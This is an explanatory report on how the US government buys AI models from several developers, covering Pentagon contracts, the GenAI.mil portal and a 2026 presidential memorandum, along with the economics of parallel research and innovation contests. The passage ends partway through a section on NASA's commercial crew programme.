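# Government procurement of AI from several developers and its effect on safety and innovation

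## How governments buy AI from several developers

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from private firms. In the past few years it has come to include general-purpose AI models, which are large trained systems that write, summarise, translate, program and analyse on request. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models. Four American developers are prominent among the US government's suppliers: Anthropic, maker of Claude; Google, maker of Gemini; OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT; and xAI, maker of Grok, which is Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX.

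Multi-vendor procurement means buying the same kind of AI system from two or more developers, at once or in turn. The United States has moved towards it since 2025. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, hired four developers in the summer of 2025 and reached agreements with eight companies in May 2026. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the national security agencies to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. Officials justify the approach on grounds of quality and dependability. Whether it also makes AI safer or speeds up innovation depends a good deal on the form of contract, which part of the system has several suppliers, and what the buyer wants them for.

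### Forms of contract

An air force that wants software to summarise its aircraft maintenance records could use a single award, in which it invites bids and signs one contract with one developer for the whole job. Developers compete hard, but only until the contract is signed. Afterwards, the air force deals with one firm's engineers and one set of security approvals, which keeps administrative costs low. Its main leverage over the developer is then the prospect of renewal.

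Under a multiple-award contract, the government signs with several suppliers, who may then compete for each order. The air force might sign with, say, four developers on common terms and guarantee each very little. When it needs a maintenance job done, it describes the task, the four make offers, and one gets the order. A later job on fuel logistics may go to another. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 established a preference for this form of contract. It also requires agencies, with some exceptions, to give every contract holder a fair opportunity to win each order above a small value. The headline figure on such a contract is the most that the government may order. The government commits money only when an official "obligates" it, usually order by order.

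Congress allows the Pentagon to pay firms to develop and demonstrate prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most ordinary procurement regulations. The Pentagon may then award a firm a follow-on production contract without a new competition, provided it chose the firm competitively and the prototype succeeded. Much of the choice of supplier therefore happens at the prototype stage, and a buyer that pays for only one prototype has probably picked its production supplier already. A buyer can delay that choice through parallel development, which means paying several teams to attempt the same thing by different routes and choosing after seeing all their prototypes work.

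"Framework agreement" is the usual British and European term for a contract that fixes the conditions, and often the maximum prices, on which public bodies can buy later. A ministry or hospital then buys ("calls off") what it needs, either directly from a listed supplier or after a smaller competition among the listed firms. A framework with several suppliers works much like an American multiple-award contract.

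A portal lets employees choose a model instead of leaving the choice to the contracting office. The buyer sets up one website with one login, connects models from several developers, and lets staff pick one for each task. A maintenance sergeant, for example, can have two models summarize the same records in one morning and compare the results, a test too small to justify a formal competition. The government still needs some kind of contract with every developer or with a reseller.

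### Model, cloud, chips and integrator

A government office gets an AI service through several firms. The developer trains the model. A cloud company runs it in data centres that the government has approved for data of a given sensitivity. The data centres need specialised chips, which come mostly from NVIDIA. An integrator then builds the model into the software that officials use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's June order, gives a longer list under the heading "AI technology stack", from chips and networking through data pipelines and models to applications.

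Companies that integrate AI models into other products matter more than the public debate about developers suggests. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said its staff could use language models through an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage and within the department's own data platforms, including Advana and the Maven Smart System. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, supplies Maven, so a commander who used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven was using Palantir's product, and the Pentagon depended on Anthropic through Palantir.

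Each layer can have one supplier or many, so a count of vendors is meaningful only if it specifies the layer. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI revised its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds, and then formed a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS). A department could therefore reach one developer's models through two clouds. A department could also use models from three developers that all run in one cloud and reach users through one integrator's software. It would then have a choice of models but no protection against an outage in that cloud.

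### Three aims that call for different purchases

Officials who argue for several vendors tend to run together three things they might want: the best system, a spare, and bargaining power.

One reason to buy AI from several developers is to find the best system. Developers often overtake one another, so a buyer tied to one may end up with a weaker system. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, made this argument to reporters in September 2026. Michael said that, quite apart from its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model" because the leader changes every month and perhaps every week. To find the best system, a buyer needs models that differ from one another and a way to compare them on its own work. It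 can then drop the weaker ones, at least until the next round of releases.

A government may buy a second AI system as a backup in case the first one breaks, falls out of favour or disappears from the market. The backup can be worse than the first system, but it must be ready to use, so the buyer must already have approved it for the right networks, connected it to the right software and trained people to use it. It must also not fail for the same reason as the first. In 2026 the Pentagon discovered that it had left much of this work undone. After it broke with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, it ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. About six months later, by Michael's estimate, some 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. With a ready backup, the switch would probably have taken days or weeks.

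A government that can take its business elsewhere has more power to bargain for a lower price or different terms. In a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that defence officials hoped their deals with other companies would push Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" standard. This contract term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own rules. The letter is weak evidence of motive, because Warren is a critic of the policy and was relying on press reports of what officials hoped, but buyers ordinarily use competing suppliers as leverage. A buyer with four willing suppliers can insist that each do more safety testing or impose fewer restrictions.

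The aims also conflict. A buyer that cares only about getting the best system will give all its orders to one developer and let the others decline, which leaves it without a backup. Keeping a backup means deliberately paying for a second-best system. Promising to keep every supplier is sensible insurance, but it weakens the buyer's threat to leave any one of them.

### The four awards of July 2025

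On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The firms were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, for use in warfighting, intelligence and office administration. The Pentagon did not specify the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

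The four ceilings add up to $800 million but are a poor guide to spending. The official announcement of OpenAI's award in June showed that the Pentagon was obligating just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the ceiling (Breaking Defense, 2025). HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, later recorded a one-year extension of the prototype agreement, to 15 June 2027, and a one-dollar increase in its potential value, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. A database entry may not capture everything that a department spends on a company's products, some of which will run through resellers and integrators.

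The Pentagon's notice, which HigherGov reproduces, describes OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount prototype "other transaction". Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, reported that all four awards ran for two years. The firms received individual agreements rather than places on one multiple-award contract, so nothing in the announcements obliged the Pentagon to put each new task to all four. CDAO also did not announce a common problem for them to solve, a shared test, or a date for choosing among them. Parallel development in the full sense needs all three, so the awards as announced look closer to four separate purchasing arrangements.

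The awards also did little at first for the most sensitive work. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's original partners with models in classified workflows, and it had them there through Palantir. The department had contracts with four developers but, as Michael later complained, still depended on one of them where it was hardest to replace.

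### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would deploy AI on its classified networks. Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* lists them as AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined within hours. The agreements cover two of the levels the Pentagon uses to rate cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. Impact Level 6 is for secret information, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. In the official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department limits the use of the products only with the phrase "lawful operational use" and promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Vendor lock-in is a buyer's dependence on one supplier because leaving it would cost too much.

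The release introduces all eight as frontier AI companies. They are not eight makers of the same thing.

| Company | Main contribution | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT models | Model |
| SpaceX | Grok models, through xAI | Model |
| Google | Gemini models, and a large cloud business | Model and cloud |
| Reflection | Start-up with backing from NVIDIA; no public model when Warren wrote in July 2026 | Model (prospective) |
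| NVIDIA | AI chips, and some open-weight models | Chips and model |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | Mainly cloud |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | Mainly cloud |
| Oracle | Cloud services | Cloud |

Michael drew the same distinction when he explained the agreements on television. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that he spoke of open-source providers, proprietary model companies, and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS", which together gave the department "diversity of supply". Officials generally use "open source" to mean open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Although the list had eight companies, someone looking to replace Claude in May 2026 would have found only three established families of proprietary frontier models on it: ChatGPT, Gemini and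 Grok. That was still a real gain over having only one.

Much about the agreements remains unknown. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details, but the department did not disclose prices or say when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorised to operate on classified networks. Two months later, Warren asked Hegseth for the contract texts, any differences between the companies' terms, the criteria for choosing Reflection, and any tests the department uses to compare different providers' models on a given task. Without knowing how the Pentagon compares models, outsiders cannot tell whether it is looking for the best system or only adding suppliers.

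Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to advise the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was long overdue. She cited concerns about lock-in and argued that people who can put the same question to several models see for themselves that the answers differ in accuracy and speed, which may make them less inclined to trust any machine too readily. This benefit is plausible, but it depends on users having the models side by side.

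### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon employees might do so through GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It operates at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Defense One reported in May that the newly agreed classified tools would arrive through GenAI.mil, but Vincent explained in September that classified systems and the portal have different suppliers and deployment methods.

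For more than eight months after its launch, the portal offered only Google's Gemini models. Officials had said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two went live on 31 August 2026. Most of the portal's growth came before then. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users after five months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million in early July.

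User numbers show that people are logging in, but they don't measure whether the portal helps anyone find a better model. In September, Michael offered some comparisons from classified use. He said soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". These are the impressions of a senior official whose department was in court against Anthropic at the time, and he mentioned no test behind them. They do fit Kahn's expectation that users notice differences once they have a choice.

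A portal can also limit how much of each model users get. One official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, saying it had no programming interface to let other software call the models, no connection to the inbox and no way to build agents. The War Department, however, claims that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May. Perhaps the two mean different things by "agent". If a portal reduces three competing products to similar chat windows, a buyer who compares them there is comparing only part of what each developer sells.

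### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that develop, deploy or use national security systems.

Section 4(a), a single sentence, contains the instruction on multiple vendors. It gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence elements 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to review and revise how they buy, so that they can quickly take in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Its stated purpose is to narrow the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, which is the aim of finding the best system, with an emphasis on speed.

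Section 4(a) sets no minimum number of vendors and does not require agencies to keep two models ready for the same task or to compare them. It covers only models, so an agency could comply while running everything in one cloud. Arguably, an agency could also comply by having quick procedures that are open to several developers, even if every one of its missions depends on a single model. In section 2(b), Trump made it policy to draw on "diverse suppliers", large and small, and on both open-source and commercial technology, but he set no number or deadline.

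The memorandum shows the aim of having a backup supplier more clearly where it says that previous administrations "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The White House's *Fact Sheet* blames National Security Memorandum 25, the AI directive that President Biden signed in October 2024 and that NSPM-11 replaces. This is at best a partial explanation, because the Pentagon's reliance on Claude for classified work lasted into 2026, more than a year into Trump's term and alongside the four awards that his own officials had made.

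Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording does not make clear whether the exception for government approval applies only to modifying a system or to the other acts too. In the White House's summary, the exception for prior approval applies to disabling, degrading and modifying.

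The rule is stricter than a ban on misconduct because it applies to what a developer is able to do. A contract can forbid a developer from cutting off service, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers could still do so. To meet the rule literally, an agency would probably have to run its own copy of the model on government-controlled machines and inspect updates before accepting them. Open-weight models are well suited to this. With a proprietary model, the developer would have to hand over its most valuable asset to a facility it does not manage, or the agency would have to accept a contractual promise instead. The rule could also reduce safety. Developers often correct faults by changing a model or its filters after release, and requiring approval for every material change could delay these repairs along with unwanted alterations.

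Under section 3(b), the responsible agency heads must order the termination, as far as the law permits, of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They may do so "for default", because the supplier failed to perform, or "for convenience", a standard federal right to end a contract that requires no fault by the supplier. The order also covers subcontractors, which would include a developer whose model is part of an integrator's product. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires it, for instance for testing, sharing threat intelligence or mission-critical uses, and must report each waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

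Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as an order to end agreements with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not use those words, but the reading is reasonable. A developer that blocks certain uses through technical controls has the capability "to prevent use of" a system, which section 2(c) rules out, and the memorandum came out a few months after the break with Anthropic. It is less clear whether section 2(c) covers a developer that states a restriction in its contract but has no means of enforcing it. However agencies interpret this, sections 3(b) and 4(a) work against each other to some extent. One is meant to increase the number of vendors, while the other removes vendors whose conduct conflicts with the policy from an already small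 field of frontier developers.

The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to send the White House standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The White House and the agencies had 90 days to plan for advanced computing facilities, including an AI test range. These testing measures could matter more for safety than the sentence on vendors, because a buyer with several models and no common test has little basis for choosing among them. All of this is subject to available funds, and the memorandum creates no right that an outside party could enforce in court.

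### After the October deadline

There is little evidence of compliance. By the end of October 2026, neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies appear to have publicly announced that they had finished the update under section 4(a). They did not have to publish it, and part of the work is presumably classified.

The most informative document is a memorandum that Michael signed on 27 October, about three weeks after the deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, he asked an advisory board to study how commercial providers can bring AI and cloud services onto classified networks. The study covers basic questions: how vendors obtain authorisation, network access and accounts, whether one security approval could count across several departments and agencies, whether existing defence procurement rules adequately support such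 purchases, and what keeps smaller firms out. The Pentagon would have had less reason to ask these questions if it had already rebuilt its processes to take in models quickly. But Congress had separately required a study of how the Pentagon organises its software work, so the review may stem as much from that requirement as from any shortfall under NSPM-11.

Other steps in the same months are consistent with compliance but don't prove it. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil under a plan from December 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes new Pentagon contract terms for language models, which implement an earlier executive order on ideological neutrality and give suppliers 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. These terms apply to every vendor and do nothing specific to bring in a second one.

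### Civilian agencies and other governments

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the central buyer for civilian departments and negotiates contracts that any federal agency can use. In August 2025 it added Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of approved suppliers. Some developers charged agencies a dollar or less for the first year. The same month, the GSA opened USAi, a portal where agencies could try models from several developers. The Pentagon also has a catalogue for buying AI and a portal for trying it, but its secrecy restrictions are much tighter.

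GSA has since begun to deal with the problem of layers through a clause issued on 28 September 2026 and effective from 19 October. The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that one firm may develop the model, another host it and a third integrate it, but the contractor that deals with the government is responsible for meeting the requirements even if it has no control over the model. That contractor must pass certain duties down to its subcontractors and give notice of changes and incidents. The clause also covers moving data out at the end of a contract. An integrator that offers three developers' models will need adequate information from all three, which could make a wide choice of models more expensive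 to offer but should also leave the agency better informed about each.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 defines a framework as a contract that provides for the future award of contracts to one or more suppliers. The central purchasing body has long run one called G-Cloud, through which public bodies buy cloud services from a very large number of firms. In 2020 it added a purchasing system for AI that suppliers could join at any time. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but these are non-binding statements of intent to cooperate, not purchases. The *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that Humphrey, a set of AI tools that the civil service builds for itself, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the government paid for them by use through its existing cloud contracts.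 That arrangement makes it easy to change models, since the civil service owns the application and has promised no developer a fixed volume of business, but it leaves the civil service dependent on the cloud companies.

Canada started earlier, in 2019, with a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers that initially had more than 70 firms. Departments can invite bids from the list for contracts in three bands, worth up to 1 million, 4 million and 9 million Canadian dollars. The list predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and most of the firms on it sell analysis, consulting or custom software. Dozens of suppliers can therefore compete for a department's order even when several of their bids use the same American model.

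## Why several attempts can find a better system than one

Buying from several developers leads to a better system only if their attempts differ and the buyer can learn which is best before spending most of the money. If seventy firms built their bids on the same American model, for example, the government would still have only one attempt at the model. Economists developed this argument for weapons in the 1950s. Much of it applies to AI, and so does the main objection to it.

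### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, spent much of the 1950s studying how the Air Force developed weapons. Its economists found that cost estimates made before development were often badly wrong, especially for projects that needed large technical advances. One of them, Richard Nelson, concluded that buyers who cannot tell in advance which design will work should start several and choose once they know more. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought this suited the Air Force best when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design to back, and could build a prototype for a small fraction of the whole system's cost.

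F. M. Scherer, a Harvard economist who had worked on the problem since the early 1960s, revisits a 1961 article's example of an imaginary fighter programme in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and has a 40% chance of being a good design. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes only one, choosing a good design if any of them is good.

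The table gives the expected results. The rows for three and four prototypes follow from the same assumptions, and the last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting, the value Nelson used.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
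| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

A second prototype raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64%. A good design saves $50 million, so the extra 24 percentage points are worth $12 million. The prototype costs $10 million, so it pays for itself even if time has no value. A third prototype adds only 14 points, which save about $7 million in development and four months of waiting. It is worth building only because the Air Force is in a hurry, and a fourth is not worth building.

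The last row of the table reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared one prototype with several built at once but left out trying designs in turn. Trying designs in turn means building and testing one, then starting another only if the first is poor. This is the cheapest plan in the table and the slowest. On these figures, it is better than building several at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

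Scherer's other calculations favour a mix of simultaneous and successive attempts. In one of them, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the attempts must be made in one year, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If the buyer can spread them over two years and stop early after a success, it should plan for up to 174, and the chance rises to 83%. Further rounds add little profit. He also found that the case for successive attempts is stronger when the buyer learns something from each failure that helps with the next attempt.

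When a government buys AI, a trial on the office's own work serves as the prototype. Full development corresponds to security approval, connection to existing software and staff training. On an unclassified portal, the trial is cheap and comes early, much as Nelson wanted. On a classified network, a vendor needs authorisation before anyone can try its model on real material, so the buyer spends much of the money before it learns how well the model works. Nelson's argument is therefore weaker on the networks where the Pentagon depended most on a single model. Trying models in turn also costs more there than Scherer calculated, because he assumed that dropping a failed design was free, and the Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude.

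### How much better the best of several is

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose each developer produces one candidate system, and the candidates' quality varies independently, following a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how widely quality varies, and about one candidate in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean. On average, the best of two candidates is then 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four is 1.03 above, and the best of eight is 1.42 above. Going from four developers to eight therefore adds less than going from two to four.

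AI models from different developers probably resemble one another because the developers use similar data and methods. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of any two candidates, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The part of quality that candidates share raises or lowers all of them together, so choosing the best one benefits only from the part that differs. The standard deviation of that part is √(1 − ρ) times the standard deviation of a candidate's overall quality.

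A buyer also has to pick on the basis of a test, a demonstration or users' opinions, none of which measures quality exactly. Let r be the correlation between the buyer's measure and the true differences. The candidate with the highest measured score then has, on average, only a fraction r of the lead that the truly best one would have. Putting these together:

expected gain = r × √(1 − ρ) × (the best-of-n figure)

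| Vendors | Independent, measured perfectly | ρ = 0.5, measured perfectly | ρ = 0.5, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The values of 0.5 are illustrative, not estimates for any real set of models. With these values, a buyer with four vendors gains 0.36 standard deviations over picking one at random, about a third of the gain in the ideal case, and a buyer with eight gains 0.50. Improving the test enough to raise r from 0.5 to 0.7 would help a buyer with four vendors as much as doubling the number of vendors to eight. For the Pentagon, which has not disclosed how it compares models, improving the test may be more useful than adding vendors.

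The gain comes from comparing several candidates, which a buyer can also do by holding a competition among four developers and signing with only one. But the competition selects the best of the four on the day of the award, often from written proposals. If proposals have an r of 0.3 and trials on real work have an r of 0.6, using trials doubles the gain from four vendors from 0.22 to 0.44. (These numbers are again only illustrative.) The choice also becomes outdated as developers overtake one another, whereas a buyer with several vendors can choose again after each round of releases if it repeats the tests.

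The bell curve may understate the value of extra attempts when quality is very uneven. In the studies that Scherer reviews, the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in 48% to 93% of all profits. He simulated this pattern with 40 sets of 100 payoffs each. The average payoff was about $7,000, while the best in each set averaged about $335,000. With outcomes like that, one more attempt is occasionally worth far more than all the others. Frontier models may not differ from one another so unevenly, however. If four of them are nearly equal on a task, the standard deviation is small, and so is any gain measured in standard deviations.

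The formula also gives a reason to prefer several developers to several teams inside one. Scherer points out that an organisation running many attempts tends to favour certain technical approaches, which makes its attempts alike and lowers their combined value. This means ρ is higher within a firm than between firms. Several developers would lose much of that advantage if they all favoured the same approaches.

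### When quality means safety

The analysis above applies to safety if the buyer chooses on safety. A buyer that picks the most capable model is in effect using capability as its measure of safety, so r becomes the correlation between the two. If they are unrelated, r is zero, and choosing among eight vendors gives no more safety than using one. If more capable models tend to be a little less safe, so that r is −0.2, then with ρ at 0.5 a choice among four vendors lowers safety by 0.15 standard deviations and a choice among eight lowers it by 0.20. So the common claim that competition between vendors will produce the safest system depends on what the buyer rewards and how well anyone can measure safety.

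A buyer must also drop the candidates that do badly. The worst of four independent systems is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, as far below it as the best is above. A portal that keeps all four in service leaves the least safe one available to every user. For some harms the average hardly matters, because an intruder who can reach a network through any of four models will look for the one that is easiest to fool.

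Safety requirements often set a pass mark, so a buyer needs at least one candidate that meets it. Suppose one candidate in five is safe enough to deploy. A buyer with one candidate has a 20% chance of having a safe one, while a buyer with four independent candidates has a 59% chance of having at least one. If all the developers make the same mistake, the chance stays close to 20%.

But the test can also be wrong. Suppose it passes every safe system and mistakenly passes one unsafe system in ten, and the buyer deploys one of the systems that pass. With one candidate, the buyer deploys a safe system 20% of the time, an unsafe one 8% of the time, and otherwise nothing. With four, the figures are about 52% and 21%. The proportion of unsafe systems among those deployed is the same, but the buyer is more likely to deploy an unsafe system instead of waiting, because the test has four chances to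 pass one by mistake. This is a reason to make the test stricter as the number of candidates grows.

### The objection from diluted effort

The quality of a candidate system depends on the developer's effort as well as luck, and developers may try less when more of them compete. If two equally able firms compete for a $100 million contract, each can expect $50 million on average. With eight firms, each can expect only $12.5 million, so each has less reason to spend heavily on winning.

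*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) models a research tournament, in which a sponsor promises a fixed prize for the most valuable innovation. Sponsors use tournaments because they cannot observe researchers' effort and courts cannot verify the quality of the results. A government faces both problems when it asks for careful safety work. In Taylor's model, each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants rises, so the sponsor does better by limiting entry.

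Che and Gale (2003) found in *Optimal Design of Research Contests* that, in a large class of contests, the buyer does best to invite just two suppliers and let them bid on the size of the prize as well as compete on quality. If one supplier is stronger, the buyer should handicap it. This is probably because a weaker supplier that expects to lose stops trying, and the stronger one then has no need to try either.

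Their result assumes that innovators cannot profit by marketing the innovation themselves, which fits commercial AI badly. OpenAI and Google sell their models to businesses and consumers, and would hardly slow their main research because a seventh and an eighth firm joined them on a Pentagon list. The argument for two suppliers is much more relevant to work that only a government would buy, such as fitting a model to a classified intelligence system.

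In theory, too, adding contestants can raise or lower effort. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, which combines theory with laboratory and field experiments, finds that the direction depends on how luck is distributed. Effort rises with the number of contestants if strokes of good luck are common and falls if they are rare. One way to understand this is that when many rivals bunch together near the top, a little more work gets a contestant past several of them.

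The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from programming competitions. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used records from TopCoder, a company that runs contests for software developers. Entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and an automatic system scored their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder split the several hundred entrants in each event into "rooms" of up to 20, who competed directly with one another. Room sizes varied more or less by accident, because entrants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some who had registered failed to appear. The paper could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem, adjusting for the contestants' past ratings. It had 9,661 observations, each of one room working on one problem, covering 645 problems between 2001 and 2007.

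Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, from a typical average of about 283. The top score fell by only 0.88 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This seems to be because a larger room was more likely to contain someone with an unusually good solution, which roughly offset the effect of the general decline in performance on the winning score.

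The effect of extra competitors depended heavily on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field and had a standard solution method. One asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overlapping bridge out from the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were right. On such problems, each extra competitor lowered the top score by 5.46 points. Other problems mixed several fields. One about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On mixed problems, each extra competitor raised the top score by about 2.2 points. The researchers report a significant difference between the two kinds of problem, but the 2.2-point gain by itself may not differ reliably from zero.

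This supports Nelson's view that several attempts help most when nobody knows the right approach. It does not show whether a government should have two AI vendors or eight, because 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, and these were individuals working for about an hour, while an AI developer commits large teams and budgets for months. The effect was about the same in contests without prize money, so rank and reputation may explain it as much as a smaller expected cash reward does.

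The effect of adding rivals also depends on a contestant's skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment, and found that most did worse as the number of rivals rose, while the most skilled did better. If firms behave similarly, which is a large assumption, a crowded field would discourage smaller AI developers more than the leaders.

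Under the best-of-n formula, with ρ and r both at 0.5, moving from four vendors to eight gains the buyer 0.14 standard deviations in quality. But each vendor is then less likely to win and may put in less effort. If that lowered the candidates' average quality by more than 0.14 standard deviations, the buyer would have been better off with four. A buyer with poor tests gains less from the extra vendors, so a smaller drop in quality would cancel the gain. Boudreau and colleagues also note that limiting entry reduces what the organiser has to pay for evaluation.

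### Whether buying a finished model pays for any search

The Air Force that Nelson described paid for prototypes that would not have existed otherwise. An agency that buys access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok is choosing among models that their developers built for a much larger market. It can still get the gain in the formula, and at low cost, because other customers have paid for the attempts. The objection about effort is also much weaker, because the developers have already done the work. But such a purchase adds no new attempts, so this kind of multi-vendor buying deserves credit for new inventions only to the extent that developers build future models with government sales in mind.

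The four Pentagon awards of July 2025 did fund prototypes, but the money committed to OpenAI at signing would have covered only some adaptation of an existing model. A new model would have cost far more.

The small size of a development payment may matter less if a large order follows. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) examines how a buyer should reward research when it can offer both cash and the contract to carry out the resulting project. It finds that the buyer should rely mainly on the contract and use cash as a supplement. The buyer should favour the innovator in awarding the contract when the innovation is valuable enough, and handicap it when the value is low. The Pentagon has a similar tool in follow-on production contracts for successful prototypes. A developer would search harder if it believed that these orders would come and would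 be large compared with its other business.

Even paid attempts can be redundant. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, a theoretical article, shows that competition between private firms can produce too much duplicate research, even though uncertainty justifies some. Where several developers are already racing to build a better general-purpose model, public money for another similar attempt probably achieves little. It is likely to achieve more on problems that commercial customers do not pay developers to solve, such as how to check that a model behaves the same way on an isolated military network as it did in its developer's tests. A department that paid three teams to try different approaches to that problem, compared the results on a common test and adopted the best would be doing what Nelson proposed, even if all three teams worked on the same underlying model.

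## Programmes that paid for several approaches at once

Nelson's fighter was a hypothetical example, but several American agencies have since done roughly what he proposed. NASA paid two companies to build spacecraft for the same job. The health and defense departments backed six COVID-19 vaccines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, ran an open competition for new encryption methods. People cite these programmes because they produced something that works, which makes them a biased sample. The US Navy also built two designs of one warship, with much worse results.

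### Two spacecraft for one space station

After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it could not send astronauts to the International Space Station itself. It bought seats on Russia's Soyuz at $21 million to $86 million per round trip, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). To get an American alternative, NASA divided $1.5 billion among eight companies, using agreements much like the Pentagon's "other transactions".

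In September 2014 NASA narrowed the field to two companies, awarding Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion. Sierra Nevada, which NASA had also funded in earlier rounds, received no further funding for its Dream Chaser spaceplane, as Air & Space Magazine's *Boeing, SpaceX Win NASA Commercial Crew Award* reports. NASA hoped to end its reliance on Russia in 2017.

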